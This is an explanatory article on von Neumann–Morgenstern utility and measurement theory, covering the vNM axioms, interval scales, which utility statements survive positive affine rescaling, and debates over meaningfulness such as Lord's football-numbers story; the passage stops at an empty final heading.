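# Meaningful claims about utility when utility is unique up to positive affine transformation

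## What does it mean for utility to be unique up to positive affine transformation?

In decision theory, a utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more. In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, the agent also ranks risky options by their expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. If a function u represents an agent's preferences in this way, then so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Replacing u with au + b is called a positive affine transformation. Utility is unique "up to" such transformations, meaning that the agent's preferences determine everything about the function except the choice of a and b.

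Utility is often compared to temperature. A Fahrenheit reading is 1.8 times the Celsius reading plus 32, and no fact about the weather makes either scale the right one.

### From order to numbers

At the start of the 20th century, it was not obvious that utility could be measured with numbers. Ordinalists such as the economist Vilfredo Pareto held that people's choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that choices show only the order of their preferences. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. These choices reveal a ranking, but the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking no better than 100, 0 and −8.

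If that is all the evidence there can be, expected utility theory's advice would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose this person can have either coffee for certain or a coin toss between tea and milk. On the first set of numbers, both options have an expected utility of 2. On the second, coffee has an expected utility of 0 and the coin toss has 46, so the coin toss is better.

We can solve this problem by looking at choices between gambles as well as choices between drinks. The philosopher Frank Ramsey saw this in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the method in their 1944 book on game theory. Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* dates the recovery of expected utility theory from their work. The utilities their method yields are now called von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities.

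### The four axioms

A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a stated probability. A sure outcome is a lottery with probability 1 on that outcome. Two lotteries can be mixed by tossing a biased coin to decide which one to play. The result is also a lottery, and each outcome's probability is found by multiplying its probability in each lottery by the chance of playing that lottery, then adding the two products. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes. One lottery has probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A 60% chance of playing the first and a 40% chance of playing the second gives a mixture with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

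The vNM axioms are four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity. An agent who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C, and indifference carries over in the same way.
3. Continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.
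4. Independence. If the agent prefers A to B, then a given chance of A with C otherwise is better than the same chance of B with C otherwise, whatever C may be. If A and B are equally good, so are the two mixtures.

Completeness is an idealization, since people find some options hard to compare. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with cyclical preferences would accept a series of trades, each attractive, and end up worse off than at the start. Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest improvement.

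Independence is the most important of the axioms and the most criticized. Its rationale is that the coin decides between C and the other prize, so the agent never receives both, and C should not affect how A compares with B. Many people nevertheless violate the axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choice problems in which changing a component common to both options changes which option people pick. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book made the axiom famous but does not state it. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace its first published statements to Jacob Marschak and John Nash in 1950. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed independence implicitly when they applied probabilities to whole classes of equally good lotteries, which makes sense only if swapping a lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture.

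Some presentations list a fifth axiom, that an agent cares only about the final probabilities of the prizes and not about how many stages of gambling lead to them. Li does not need it, because the definition of a mixture already includes multiplying the probabilities through.

### The theorem

The existence part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that an agent who satisfies the axioms has a utility function u such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The uniqueness part is that another function v represents the agent's preferences in the same way if and only if v = au + b for some positive a and some b. In *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, Peterson also proves the converse of the existence part, that anyone whose preferences have such a representation satisfies the axioms.

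Li proved both parts in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But Li's continuity axiom needs a repair. It applies whenever A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and A is strictly better than C. When B is A itself, the axiom requires some mixture of A with the worse lottery C to be strictly better than A, which independence forbids. So only an agent indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy both axioms as Li states them. Using strict preferences throughout, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does, removes the problem.

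### Building a scale from three outcomes

The existence part is easiest to believe after building a utility function by hand. Suppose an agent prefers a fortnight by the sea (x) to a weekend there (y), and prefers the weekend to staying at home (z). We can score z as 0 and x as 1. Both scores are free choices, like marking the freezing point of water as 0 and the boiling point as 100.

Now the agent chooses between y for certain and a lottery that gives x with probability p and z otherwise. The agent presumably takes the lottery when p is 0.99 and y when p is 0.01. By independence, a larger chance of x always makes the lottery better, so the agent switches only once as p rises. By continuity, there is no jump at the switch, so the two options are equally good at exactly one value of p.

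Suppose that value is 0.6. The lottery then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Since y is exactly as good as the lottery, u(y) = 0.6.

We can use the same questions to assign utilities to outcomes outside the two anchors. Suppose a month by the sea is better than x, and the agent is indifferent between x for certain and an even chance of the month or z. Then half the month's utility equals 1, so the month has utility 2. Similarly, if w is worse than z and the agent is indifferent between z for certain and an even chance of x or w, then w has utility −1.

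*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends using expected utility to find the utilities, even though this may look circular. It argues that people measure anything they cannot observe directly by assuming a link between the hidden quantity and something visible, then using the link to infer the quantity, as a thermometer maker does with the expansion of mercury. The assumption can be false. An agent who violates continuity might prefer x to y and yet prefer y to every lottery between x and z, even one with a 99.9999% chance of x. No value of p makes this agent indifferent between y and the lottery, so the method cannot assign a utility to y.

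So far the method has assigned utilities only to single outcomes, but the theorem covers all lotteries. Independence lets us extend the method to them. Suppose a lottery L gives x with probability 0.2, y with probability 0.5 and z with probability 0.3. The agent regards y as exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of x with z otherwise, so by independence, replacing y in L with that lottery leaves L exactly as good. The chance of x is now 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and the rest is z. The expected utility of L is also 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5. Every lottery over the three outcomes can be reduced in this way to some chance of x with z otherwise, and that chance equals its expected utility. An agent who prefers a bigger chance of x therefore ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

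### Changing the numbers without changing the choices

Multiplying every utility by 100 and adding 32 changes the utilities of z, y and x from 0, 0.6 and 1 to 32, 92 and 132.

The lottery L had an expected utility of 0.5 on the old scale. On the new scale, its expected utility is 0.2 × 132 + 0.5 × 92 + 0.3 × 32 = 82, which equals 100 × 0.5 + 32. A lottery M that gives y with probability 0.8 and z otherwise has an expected utility of 0.48 on the old scale and 80 on the new one, so L has a higher expected utility than M on both scales.

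The same holds for any pair of lotteries. Multiplying every utility by 100 multiplies every expected utility by 100. Adding 32 to every utility adds exactly 32 to every expected utility, because the probabilities in a lottery sum to one. Each lottery's score goes through the same transformation as the outcomes did, and a positive multiplier never reverses an order. (A negative one would reverse every preference, and a multiplier of zero would make all lotteries equal.)

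Other transformations can change the agent's preferences between gambles. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 0.36 and 1, which keeps the three outcomes in the same order. But it reverses the preference between y for certain and an even chance of x or z. With the original utilities, y has the higher expected utility, 0.6 to 0.5, as it should for an agent who needs a 0.6 chance of x before giving up y. With the squared utilities, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 0.5 to 0.36, so the squared function represents a different agent who is more willing to gamble.

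### Why two numbers fix all the others

Uniqueness up to positive affine transformation means that replacing u with au + b, with a > 0, preserves the representation, and that no other transformation does. The second claim takes a few lines to prove.

Let v be any function whose expected values rank lotteries as the agent does. Write b for v(z) and a for v(x) − v(z), which is positive because the agent prefers x to z. Take any outcome y between them. The agent is indifferent between y and some lottery that gives x with chance p and z otherwise, so v must give the two the same score:

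v(y) = p × v(x) + (1 − p) × v(z) = v(z) + p × (v(x) − v(z)) = ap + b.

Since p = u(y), we have v(y) = au(y) + b. For an outcome better than x or worse than z, the equation comes from the lottery used to place it on the scale, and solving that equation gives the same result.

In the example, if someone scores z as 32 and x as 132, they must score y as 32 + 0.6 × 100 = 92. Any other number would misrepresent the agent's indifference between the weekend and a 0.6 chance of a fortnight. This answers the ordinalists, because we only need to explain why assigning utilities to two drinks determines the utility of the third, not why tea has utility 3 rather than 100.

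An agent who is indifferent between all outcomes has no x and z to serve as anchors. Any constant function represents this agent's preferences.

### Kinds of scale

Measurement theorists call a scale that is unique up to positive affine transformation an interval scale. Stevens (1946) introduced the term in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, after a British committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone can measure human sensation. Stevens proposed asking which transformations of the numbers preserve the information in a scale, instead of whether something counts as measurement. The classification included the ordinal, interval and ratio scales below, along with nominal scales, on which numbers are only labels, as on football shirts. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) also describes absolute scales, on which the numbers cannot change at all.

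| Scale | Permitted change | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Which of two things has more | Hardness of minerals by scratch test |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add any number | Order, and how differences compare in size | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | All of the above, and ratios of values | Mass in kilograms or pounds |
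| Absolute | None | The numbers themselves | Number of people in a room |

On an interval scale the zero and the unit are both arbitrary. 20 degrees Celsius looks like twice 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Mass has an arbitrary unit and a real zero. Suppes and Zinnes point out that "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear meaning until someone supplies the unit, while the ratio of the novelist's weight to Jane Austen's is the same in pounds and in kilograms. (Temperature, too, gets a ratio scale once physicists measure it from absolute zero.)

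vNM utility belongs in the interval row. Economists often express this by calling it cardinal, and Wakker and Zank (1999), in *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility*, define the word by exactly the freedom to multiply by a positive number and add a constant. Other writers, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* among them, call ratio scales cardinal as well, so the word alone does not settle whether the zero is arbitrary.

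The type of a scale depends on which facts the numbers represent and how they represent them, as Suppes and Zinnes stress, and cannot be determined from the numbers alone. If the only facts are the agent's choices between sure outcomes, then 0, 0.6 and 1 form an ordinal scale, and their squares, 0, 0.36 and 1, would serve equally well. If the expected values of the numbers must also match the agent's choices between lotteries, the squares no longer work, and only functions of the form au + b with a > 0 remain.

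## Which statements about one agent's utility survive a change of scale?

If 0, 0.6 and 1 describe an agent's preferences no better than 32, 92 and 132 do, then a claim that is true on one scale and false on the other depends on the choice of numbers as well as the preferences. Measurement theorists have turned this observation into a test that applies to any measured quantity, including utility.

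### The invariance criterion

Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, compares two claims about the sun. A physicist asked whether the sun's mass is greater than 10⁶ will want to know the unit. If the question is whether the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth, the physicist will say yes, because that claim is true in every unit of mass.

Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted transformation of the numbers in it. Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, says less formally that the truth value must not be an artifact of the particular scale values. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, quotes a remark by Roberts that the idea behind this definition is already inherent in Stevens's work on permitted transformations.

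A more neutral word for a statement that passes is "invariant". Whether the failing statements really lack meaning is a separate and disputed matter. (So is the related question of whether a scale's type limits the statistics researchers may use, which Mayo-Wilson, in *Measured Inference*, describes as a controversy of nearly 80 years.)

An invariant statement can be false or trivial. Roberts's example of a false one is "I weigh 1000 times what the Statue of Liberty weighs", which is false in every unit. "The weekend has positive utility or it does not" is trivially true on every scale, although neither half is invariant on its own. Suppes considered requiring every part of a compound statement to be invariant, but then a true and meaningful statement can have meaningless consequences. For example, "Any number greater than 2 is greater than 1" mentions no measurement, but it implies "if this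 stone's mass is greater than 2, then it is greater than 1", and neither part of that statement is invariant.

### How to run the test

For vNM utility, the permitted transformations replace u with au + b, where a is positive. To test a statement, we replace u(x) with au(x) + b for every outcome x, using the same a and b throughout, and simplify. If the result is equivalent to the original statement for every permitted a and b, the statement is invariant. One counterexample is enough to show that it is not.

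A change of scale changes only the numbers. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, give the example of a cube with sides of 4 yards. Its sides are also 12 feet, and it is the same size in either unit, whereas a cube with sides of 12 yards would be larger. Likewise, tripling every utility does not make the agent care three times as much about anything.

We can test statements about utility with the numbers from the seaside example. Let w be a week of flu, which the agent ranks below staying at home, and let m be the month by the sea. The second scale is again 100u + 32.

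| Outcome | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Flu (w) | −1 | −68 |
| Home (z) | 0 | 32 |
| Weekend (y) | 0.6 | 92 |
| Fortnight (x) | 1 | 132 |
| Month (m) | 2 | 232 |

### Order and differences

The order of outcomes survives a change of scale. If au(x) + b > au(y) + b, subtracting b from both sides and dividing by a gives u(x) > u(y). Dividing by a preserves the direction of the inequality because a is positive. The same proof covers the order of expected utilities, since a lottery with expected utility E on the old scale has expected utility aE + b on the new one.

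Differences lose the b straight away:

(au(x) + b) − (au(y) + b) = a(u(x) − u(y)).

A change of scale multiplies every difference in utility by the same positive number a, so the larger of two differences stays larger. The increase in utility from home to the weekend is bigger than the increase from the weekend to the fortnight on both scales (0.6 versus 0.4 on the first, 60 versus 40 on the second).

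If we divide one difference by another, nonzero difference, a cancels as well, so the ratio is invariant. Here it is 1.5 on either scale. Suppes and Zinnes give a temperature example with readings of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit on three successive days. The first change is 0.95 times the second, and converting to Celsius gives the same ratio. What we can infer about the agent's mind from a ratio of 1.5, if anything, is a harder question than whether the ratio is invariant.

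"The fortnight lies midway between home and the month" also passes, because it only claims that two differences are equal. (This is the indifference that gave the month its utility of 2.)

### Sums and averages

Many statements about utility compare weighted sums, and one calculation settles all of them. Move everything to one side, so that the statement has the form

c₁u(x₁) + c₂u(x₂) + … + cₙu(xₙ) > 0.

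Suppose a statement compares a weighted sum of one agent's utilities with zero. Replacing each utility u with au + b, where a > 0, multiplies the weighted sum by a and adds b times the sum of the weights. If the weights sum to zero, b drops out and the statement is invariant. Otherwise, we can make the weighted sum positive or negative by choosing b, so the statement is not invariant.

Comparisons of expected utility survive a change of scale because the probabilities on each side sum to one, so the weights sum to zero when we subtract one side from the other. "The weekend and the fortnight together have less utility than the month" does not survive, because subtracting the month's utility from the other two gives weights of 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1. If the utilities are 0.6 for the weekend, 1 for the fortnight and 2 for the month, the statement is true, since 0.6 + 1 is less than 2. Adding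 1 to every utility makes it false, since 1.6 + 2 is more than 3.

Suppes and Zinnes conclude that whether a claim is meaningful on a given scale depends on the whole claim, not just on whether it involves addition. On an interval scale, you can meaningfully claim that January's mean maximum temperature was higher than February's, even though calculating the means requires addition, but not that two days' maximum temperatures add up to more than a third day's.

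Comparing averages requires at least an interval scale. Roberts takes two groups of machines with loudness ratings from 1 (quiet) to 5 (extremely loud). The first group is rated 5, 3 and 1, with a mean of 3, and the second is rated 4, 4 and 2, with a mean of 3.33. If only the order of the ratings matters, we may rescore the five categories as 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100. The means then become 65 and 63.33, which reverses the comparison. The coin toss between tea and milk had the same problem.

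### Boundedness

A utility function is bounded if there is some number M such that every utility lies between −M and M. Boundedness is invariant. If u lies between −M and M, then au + b lies between −(aM + |b|) and aM + |b|, so it is bounded too. Conversely, if au + b is bounded, so is u, because subtracting b and dividing by a is itself a positive affine transformation.

The bound "No outcome has a utility above 2" could be true on the first scale and false on the second. The part that survives is the claim that no difference in utility exceeds some fixed multiple of the difference between the fortnight and home.

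### The Arrow–Pratt coefficient

Suppose the outcomes are amounts of wealth W and u is a smooth, increasing function of W. An agent whose utility curve bends downward is risk averse, meaning that the agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payout. The second derivative u″ measures how quickly the slope u′ changes. Replacing u with au + b, where a > 0, turns u″ into au″, which has the same sign but generally a different size. The size of u″ therefore can't measure how risk averse the agent is.

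Economists instead use −u″/u′, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion. The new scale multiplies both derivatives by a, which cancels, and b disappears on differentiation. Pratt, in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1992), a reprint of a 1964 article, explains what the coefficient measures. Take a small gamble with an average payout of zero and a variance of σ². The agent's risk premium π is the sure loss that is exactly as bad as facing the gamble. A sure loss of π changes utility by about −πu′, and the gamble changes expected utility by about ½σ²u″. Setting these equal gives

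π ≈ ½σ² × (−u″/u′).

For example, if u is the natural logarithm of wealth W, then the coefficient is 1/W. An agent with $10,000 who faces a coin toss to win or lose $1,000 has a risk premium of about ½ × 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $50 (the exact figure is $50.13). Replacing ln W with 100 ln W + 32 leaves the premium unchanged. The coefficient does depend on the unit of money, since it is a number per dollar, but changing that unit rescales wealth, not utility.

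The test can also catch errors. *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024), a set of reading notes on Pratt's article, at one point prints the risk-aversion coefficient as −u″/u. On the new scale this becomes −au″/(au + b), which still contains a and b, so the formula cannot be right. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) gives the correct formula, −u″/u′.

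If we know the coefficient at every level of wealth, we can recover u except for the arbitrary constants a and b. The coefficient is minus the derivative of log u′, so integrating its negative gives log u′ up to a constant. Exponentiating and integrating again gives u up to a second constant. The exponential of the first constant is the multiplier a, and the second constant is b.

Pratt also used ratios of utility differences to compare two people. For any two increases in wealth, where the upper one starts at or above the level where the lower one ends, he divided the utility gain from the upper increase by the gain from the lower one. Person A's coefficient of risk aversion is at least as high as person B's at every level of wealth exactly when A's ratio is no larger than B's for every such pair of increases. Each ratio uses only one person's utilities, so the comparison needs no common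 unit.

### Levels, signs and percentages

The level of a single utility does not survive a change of scale, since the weekend's utility goes from 0.6 to 92. The sign does not survive either, because adding a large enough b makes any negative utility positive, and adding a sufficiently negative b makes any positive utility negative. For example, the flu has a utility of −1 on the first scale, but adding 2 to every utility raises it to 1 without changing any of the agent's choices.

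The month has twice the utility of the fortnight on the first scale and about 1.76 times on the second. Percentage changes also depend on the scale, because they divide a difference by a level. Going from the weekend to the fortnight raises utility by 67% on the first scale and 43% on the second. Roberts gives the example "The high temperature today was five percent higher than the high temperature yesterday", which can be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius.

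Rankings by product or geometric mean can change with the scale, though this is a little less obvious. We could rank even-chance lotteries by the geometric mean of their two utilities, which is the square root of their product. On the first scale, an even chance of the month or home has a geometric mean of √(2 × 0), or 0, which is below the weekend's 0.6. If we add 1 to every utility, the lottery's geometric mean becomes √(3 × 1), or about 1.73, and the weekend's becomes 1.6, so the ranking reverses. Expected utility puts the lottery first on both scales.

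*S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 table in which Stevens allows the arithmetic mean and standard deviation on interval scales but reserves the geometric mean and percentage variation for ratio scales. Roberts points out that when several experts rate things on ratio scales, each with their own unit, the choice of units can change comparisons of arithmetic means but not of geometric means. For this reason, a study of energy use in San Diego used geometric means to combine a panel's ratings. But geometric means only solve the problem of arbitrary units, and utility also has an arbitrary zero.

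### Penalties for spread

One rule for choosing between lotteries scores each lottery by its mean utility minus k times the variance of its utility, for some fixed positive k. When utility u is rescaled to au + b, with a positive, the mean becomes a times the old mean, plus b, but the variance becomes a² times the old variance, because variance is an average of squared differences. Unless a = 1, rescaling therefore changes how heavily the rule penalizes variation relative to the mean.

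When k is 1, a lottery that gives the fortnight with probability 0.8 and home otherwise has a mean utility of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16, so it scores 0.64 and ranks above the certain weekend, which scores 0.6. If we double every utility, the lottery's mean is 1.6 and its variance is 0.64, so it scores 0.96 and ranks below the weekend, which scores 1.2.

We can avoid this in two ways. The first is to let k change with the scale, as Suppes and Zinnes do with the constant in a claim that one quantity is proportional to another. When utilities are multiplied by a, dividing k by a restores the old ranking, so "for some positive k, this person ranks lotteries by mean minus k times variance" is invariant, while the same claim with k = 1 is not. The second is to replace the variance with its square root, the standard deviation, which is multiplied only by a. Mean minus k standard deviations then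 ranks lotteries the same way on every scale, with k fixed.

It is still the wrong rule for predicting a vNM agent's choices, because the utilities already reflect the agent's attitude to risk and the agent ranks lotteries by mean utility alone.

### Why two anchors are enough

So far we have gone through statements one at a time. There is also a general description of everything that passes. Choose two outcomes that the agent does not rank equally, such as the fortnight x and home z, and define the position of any outcome y as

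t(y) = (u(y) − u(z)) / (u(x) − u(z)).

An outcome's position is a ratio of utility differences, so it has the same value whichever of the agent's utility functions we use. Every invariant statement about the agent's utility is equivalent to a statement about positions.

The function t is one of the agent's utility functions, since we get it from u by subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number. An invariant statement has the same truth value for all of the agent's utility functions, so it is true of u exactly when it is true of t, and we can replace u with t throughout. Conversely, any statement about t alone is invariant, because t is the same whichever of the agent's utility functions we start from.

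In the example, t is the first scale, so the weekend's position is 0.6. The anchors' positions are always 0 and 1, so they carry no information. Two anchors are enough because, as Luce and Suppes note, only one positive affine transformation maps a given pair of unequal numbers to another pair in the same order.

Statisticians state the same result in terms of maximal invariants. Nikulin, in *Maximal invariant*, defines a maximal invariant as a quantity that stays the same under every permitted transformation and differs between any two data sets that no permitted transformation can turn into each other. Every other invariant quantity is a function of it. Mackey and Katsevich (2014), in *STATS 300A Lecture 18*, derive the maximal invariant for data that we may shift and rescale. They subtract one value from all the others to remove b, then divide by one of the resulting differences to remove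 a, which gives the formula for t.

Their version allows a to be negative, but for utility a must be positive. Reversing all the agent's preferences would turn utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 into 0, −0.6 and −1, and the weekend's position would still be 0.6. We therefore have to state both the positions and which anchor the agent prefers.

### Repairing a failing statement

A statement that doesn't survive a change of scale usually leaves out a reference point, and we can repair it by adding one. Suppes and Zinnes do this for "This sample of ferric salt weighs 1.679 grams". Their full version says that the sample has 1.679 times the mass of the gram weight in the chemist's set, which the manufacturer has certified against the standard kilogram near Paris. This version states a ratio of masses, so it holds in any unit.

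A claim about a utility level needs two reference outcomes, because both the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, whereas mass needs only one reference object because only its unit is arbitrary. If staying at home is assigned utility 0 and the fortnight utility 1, "the weekend has utility 0.6" means that the weekend is 60% of the way in utility from staying at home to the fortnight. A claim about sign needs only the zero, so "the flu has negative utility" means that the flu is worse than staying at home.

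To make a ratio of levels meaningful, we say where we are measuring from. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* gives the example of a weather forecaster who calls a day of 40 degrees Fahrenheit twice as warm as a day of 20. The first day is twice as far above 0 degrees Fahrenheit as the second, and this remains true in Celsius, where the distances are 22.22 and 11.11 degrees. Similarly, "the month is twice as good as the fortnight" becomes "the month is twice as far above home as the fortnight is".

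The ratio depends on the reference point. The month is only 1.5 times as far above the flu as the fortnight is. Both claims are true and invariant, so anyone who uses the ratio of 2 in an argument has to explain why staying at home is the right reference point.

We can repair a variance penalty in the same way, by dividing the variance by the difference in utility between the fortnight and home. A change of scale then multiplies both the penalty and the mean by a, so k can stay fixed.

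### Which statements pass and which fail

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x is better than y | Invariant | b cancels and a is positive |
| Lottery L has higher expected utility than lottery M | Invariant | Probabilities sum to one, so b adds the same to both |
| The gap between x and y is larger than the gap between y and z | Invariant | b cancels and a multiplies both gaps |
| One gap is 1.5 times another | Invariant | b and a both cancel |
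| y lies midway between x and z | Invariant | It equates two gaps |
| Utility is bounded | Invariant | The bound moves but does not disappear |
| −u″/u′ has a certain value at a certain wealth | Invariant | Both derivatives are a times as large |
| L beats M on mean minus k standard deviations | Invariant | a multiplies both terms |
| y has utility 0.6 | Fails | a and b both change it |
| y has positive utility | Fails | b can move any outcome across zero |
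| m has twice the utility of x | Fails | b adds the same amount to unequal numbers |
| x has 67% more utility than y | Fails | It divides a gap by a level |
| The utilities of x and y add up to more than m's | Fails | b comes in twice on one side and once on the other |
| L has a higher product or geometric mean of utilities than M | Fails | Changing b can reverse the order |
| L beats M on mean minus k times variance | Fails | The mean scales with a and the variance with a² |

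## Is invariance the right test of whether a statement means anything?

Suppes and Zinnes call a statement meaningless if it fails the invariance test. Calling "the flu has negative utility" meaningless could mean any of three things.

- The statement is neither true nor false, like "the sun's mass is greater than 10⁶" when nobody has supplied a unit.
- The agent's preferences do not settle whether it is true. Perhaps the flu really is bad for this person, and not just worse than staying at home, but no choice between lotteries could reveal it.
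- The numbers in use do not express the fact. Before physicists knew about absolute zero, nobody could read off a thermometer that one object was twice as hot as another. Some objects were twice as hot as others all the same, and the Kelvin scale now expresses this.

The test permits a change of scale when the new numbers still represent the agent's preferences by expected utility. So if a statement fails the test, those preferences don't determine whether it is true. To conclude that it has no truth value, we need the further premise that there is nothing to utility besides preferences. The corresponding premise about temperature, that there is nothing to it besides ordinary thermometer readings, was false, and we can't use algebra to find out whether the premise about utility is true.

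### The case for the test

Suppes argues that if we treat 10⁶ as a pure number, with no hidden unit, no experiment or calculation could show whether the sun's mass exceeds it. Science does not need such sentences. Newton, for example, stated the second law of motion without units, saying that the change of motion is proportional to the force.

There is also a practical argument for requiring invariance. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, imagine a maths test whose scores show only the order of the children's ability. Boys might score significantly higher than girls, but the difference might not be significant once the scores are squared. Since the squares represent the order equally well, the result a researcher reports depends partly on an arbitrary choice of which numbers to use.

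These are good reasons to avoid statements that fail the test, but not to deny that they have truth values. Suppes shows that meaningful truths can have meaningless consequences even if we apply the test only to whole statements. In a world that contains a single object, "There is only one object" is true and invariant. So is the trivial statement that if a and b are the same object and a has mass 2, then b has mass 2. Together they imply that if any object has mass 2, every object does. This conclusion fails the test, because it is false of two objects with masses 2 and 3 but true if we rescale those masses to 4 and 6, because then nothing has mass 2. But a valid argument from true premises has a true conclusion, so a statement can fail the test and still be true.

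Suppes also explored treating "meaningless" as a third truth value. This makes the logic awkward because the values of a statement's parts no longer determine the value of the whole. For example, "the flu has negative utility or it does not" and "the flu has negative utility or the flu has negative utility" both join two meaningless parts with "or", but only the first is true on every scale.

### Football numbers

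The most famous attack on the test is a short story, Lord's (1953) *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, about a retired professor who taught students never to average test scores because the scores show only an order. The professor now sells football shirt numbers from a vending machine. These numbers only tell players apart, so they form a nominal scale, and any relabelling that keeps them distinct should be harmless. But the freshman team buys 1,600 numbers and complains that the sophomores are laughing at them because the numbers are too low.

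A statistician calculates that the numbers originally in the machine had a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16. The freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. The mean of 1,600 random draws has a standard deviation of 16/√1,600 = 0.4, so the freshmen's mean is 10 standard deviations too low. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, a gap that large has a probability below 1 in 100. The professor protests that nobody can add football numbers. "The numbers don't know that," the statistician replies. The professor then draws over a billion samples, and only two have a mean that far from 54.3.

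The forbidden calculation gave a sensible answer, and critics of Stevens's rules have cited the story ever since. Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the players' identities. If we relabelled all the shirts, we could still tell the players apart, but we might remove the freshmen's grounds for complaint. Relabelling therefore matters when the question is whether the machine favours low numbers.

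They also argue that the mean measures the machine's bias on an interval scale. If we combine two machines by drawing from each in turn, the mean of the combination lies midway between the two original means, and this structure fixes the scale up to positive affine transformation. The statistician's figure of 10 is a difference divided by a standard deviation, so no such transformation changes it.

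The result of the test, like the type of a scale, depends on what the numbers represent. "The weekend's number is above 0.5" is true of the first column in the seaside table and fails the test only as a claim about the agent. Lord may have agreed, since in a 1954 follow-up he accepted that conclusions about a merely ordinal property should use statistics that do not depend on the scale.

### Invariant but still not meaningful

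Passing the test does not guarantee meaning either. The mathematical psychologist Louis Narens makes this point in a book that Suppes (2006) reviews in *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness*. Some structures, including some systems of axioms for comparing probabilities, allow only the transformation that changes nothing, so every statement about them passes, however contrived. Narens therefore asks, beyond invariance, that a concept be definable in terms of others we already accept as meaningful.

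The review agrees that such cases need an extra condition, but doubts that Narens's formal device, a special predicate for "meaningful" added to set theory, is of any real use. It recommends a method that the logician Alessandro Padoa published in the early 1900s. To show that we cannot define a concept in terms of others, we find two models in which the others are the same but that concept is different.

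Padoa's method works well for utility, where it gives a precise version of the claim that preferences do not determine which outcomes have negative utility. Adding 2 to every utility makes the flu's utility positive without changing any preference between lotteries, so no definition in terms of those preferences can pick out the outcomes with negative utility. This leaves open whether anything else determines them.

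### Absolute and relative cardinality

The uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only functions whose expected values rank lotteries as the agent does. The agent's preferences don't require us to score lotteries by expected value.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that exp(EU), the exponential of a lottery's expected utility, ranks lotteries the same way expected utility does. So does any other increasing function of expected utility. They call a utility function absolutely cardinal if it is unique up to positive affine transformation without any further condition, and relatively cardinal if it is unique in this way only within a given format, such as expected utility. vNM utility is relatively cardinal.

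We can see the difference by replacing each utility u in the seaside example with v = exp(u).

| Outcome | u | v = exp(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | −1 | 0.37 |
| Home | 0 | 1 |
| Weekend | 0.6 | 1.82 |
| Fortnight | 1 | 2.72 |
| Month | 2 | 7.39 |

We can score a lottery by raising each outcome's v to the power of its probability and multiplying the results, which gives exp(EU). The expected value of v would misrepresent the agent's preferences. Under the multiplicative rule, an even chance of the fortnight or home scores √(2.72 × 1) = 1.65, which is below the weekend's 1.82, as it should be for this agent. The rule is a geometric mean weighted by probability, and it is correct here even though geometric means gave unreliable rankings in the expected-utility format.

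The order of the differences has reversed, though. On u, the step from home to the weekend (0.6) is bigger than the step from the weekend to the fortnight (0.4), but on v it is smaller (0.82 against 0.90). The agent's preferences between lotteries have not changed. In this format the permitted transformations raise every v to the same positive power and multiply by a positive constant, so comparisons of differences no longer pass the test in general.

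Probabilities can be transformed in similar ways. *Realism and representations in decision theory* illustrates its rival scales by transforming a probability p into 10p, 9p + 1 and 10 to the power p.

Baccelli and Mongin use their distinction to clarify a post-war dispute over whether von Neumann and Morgenstern had brought back the cardinal utility of earlier economists. Taking u to be absolutely cardinal was a mistake. So was calling it merely ordinal, because the expected-utility format rules out most increasing transformations of u.

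### Representation or real quantity?

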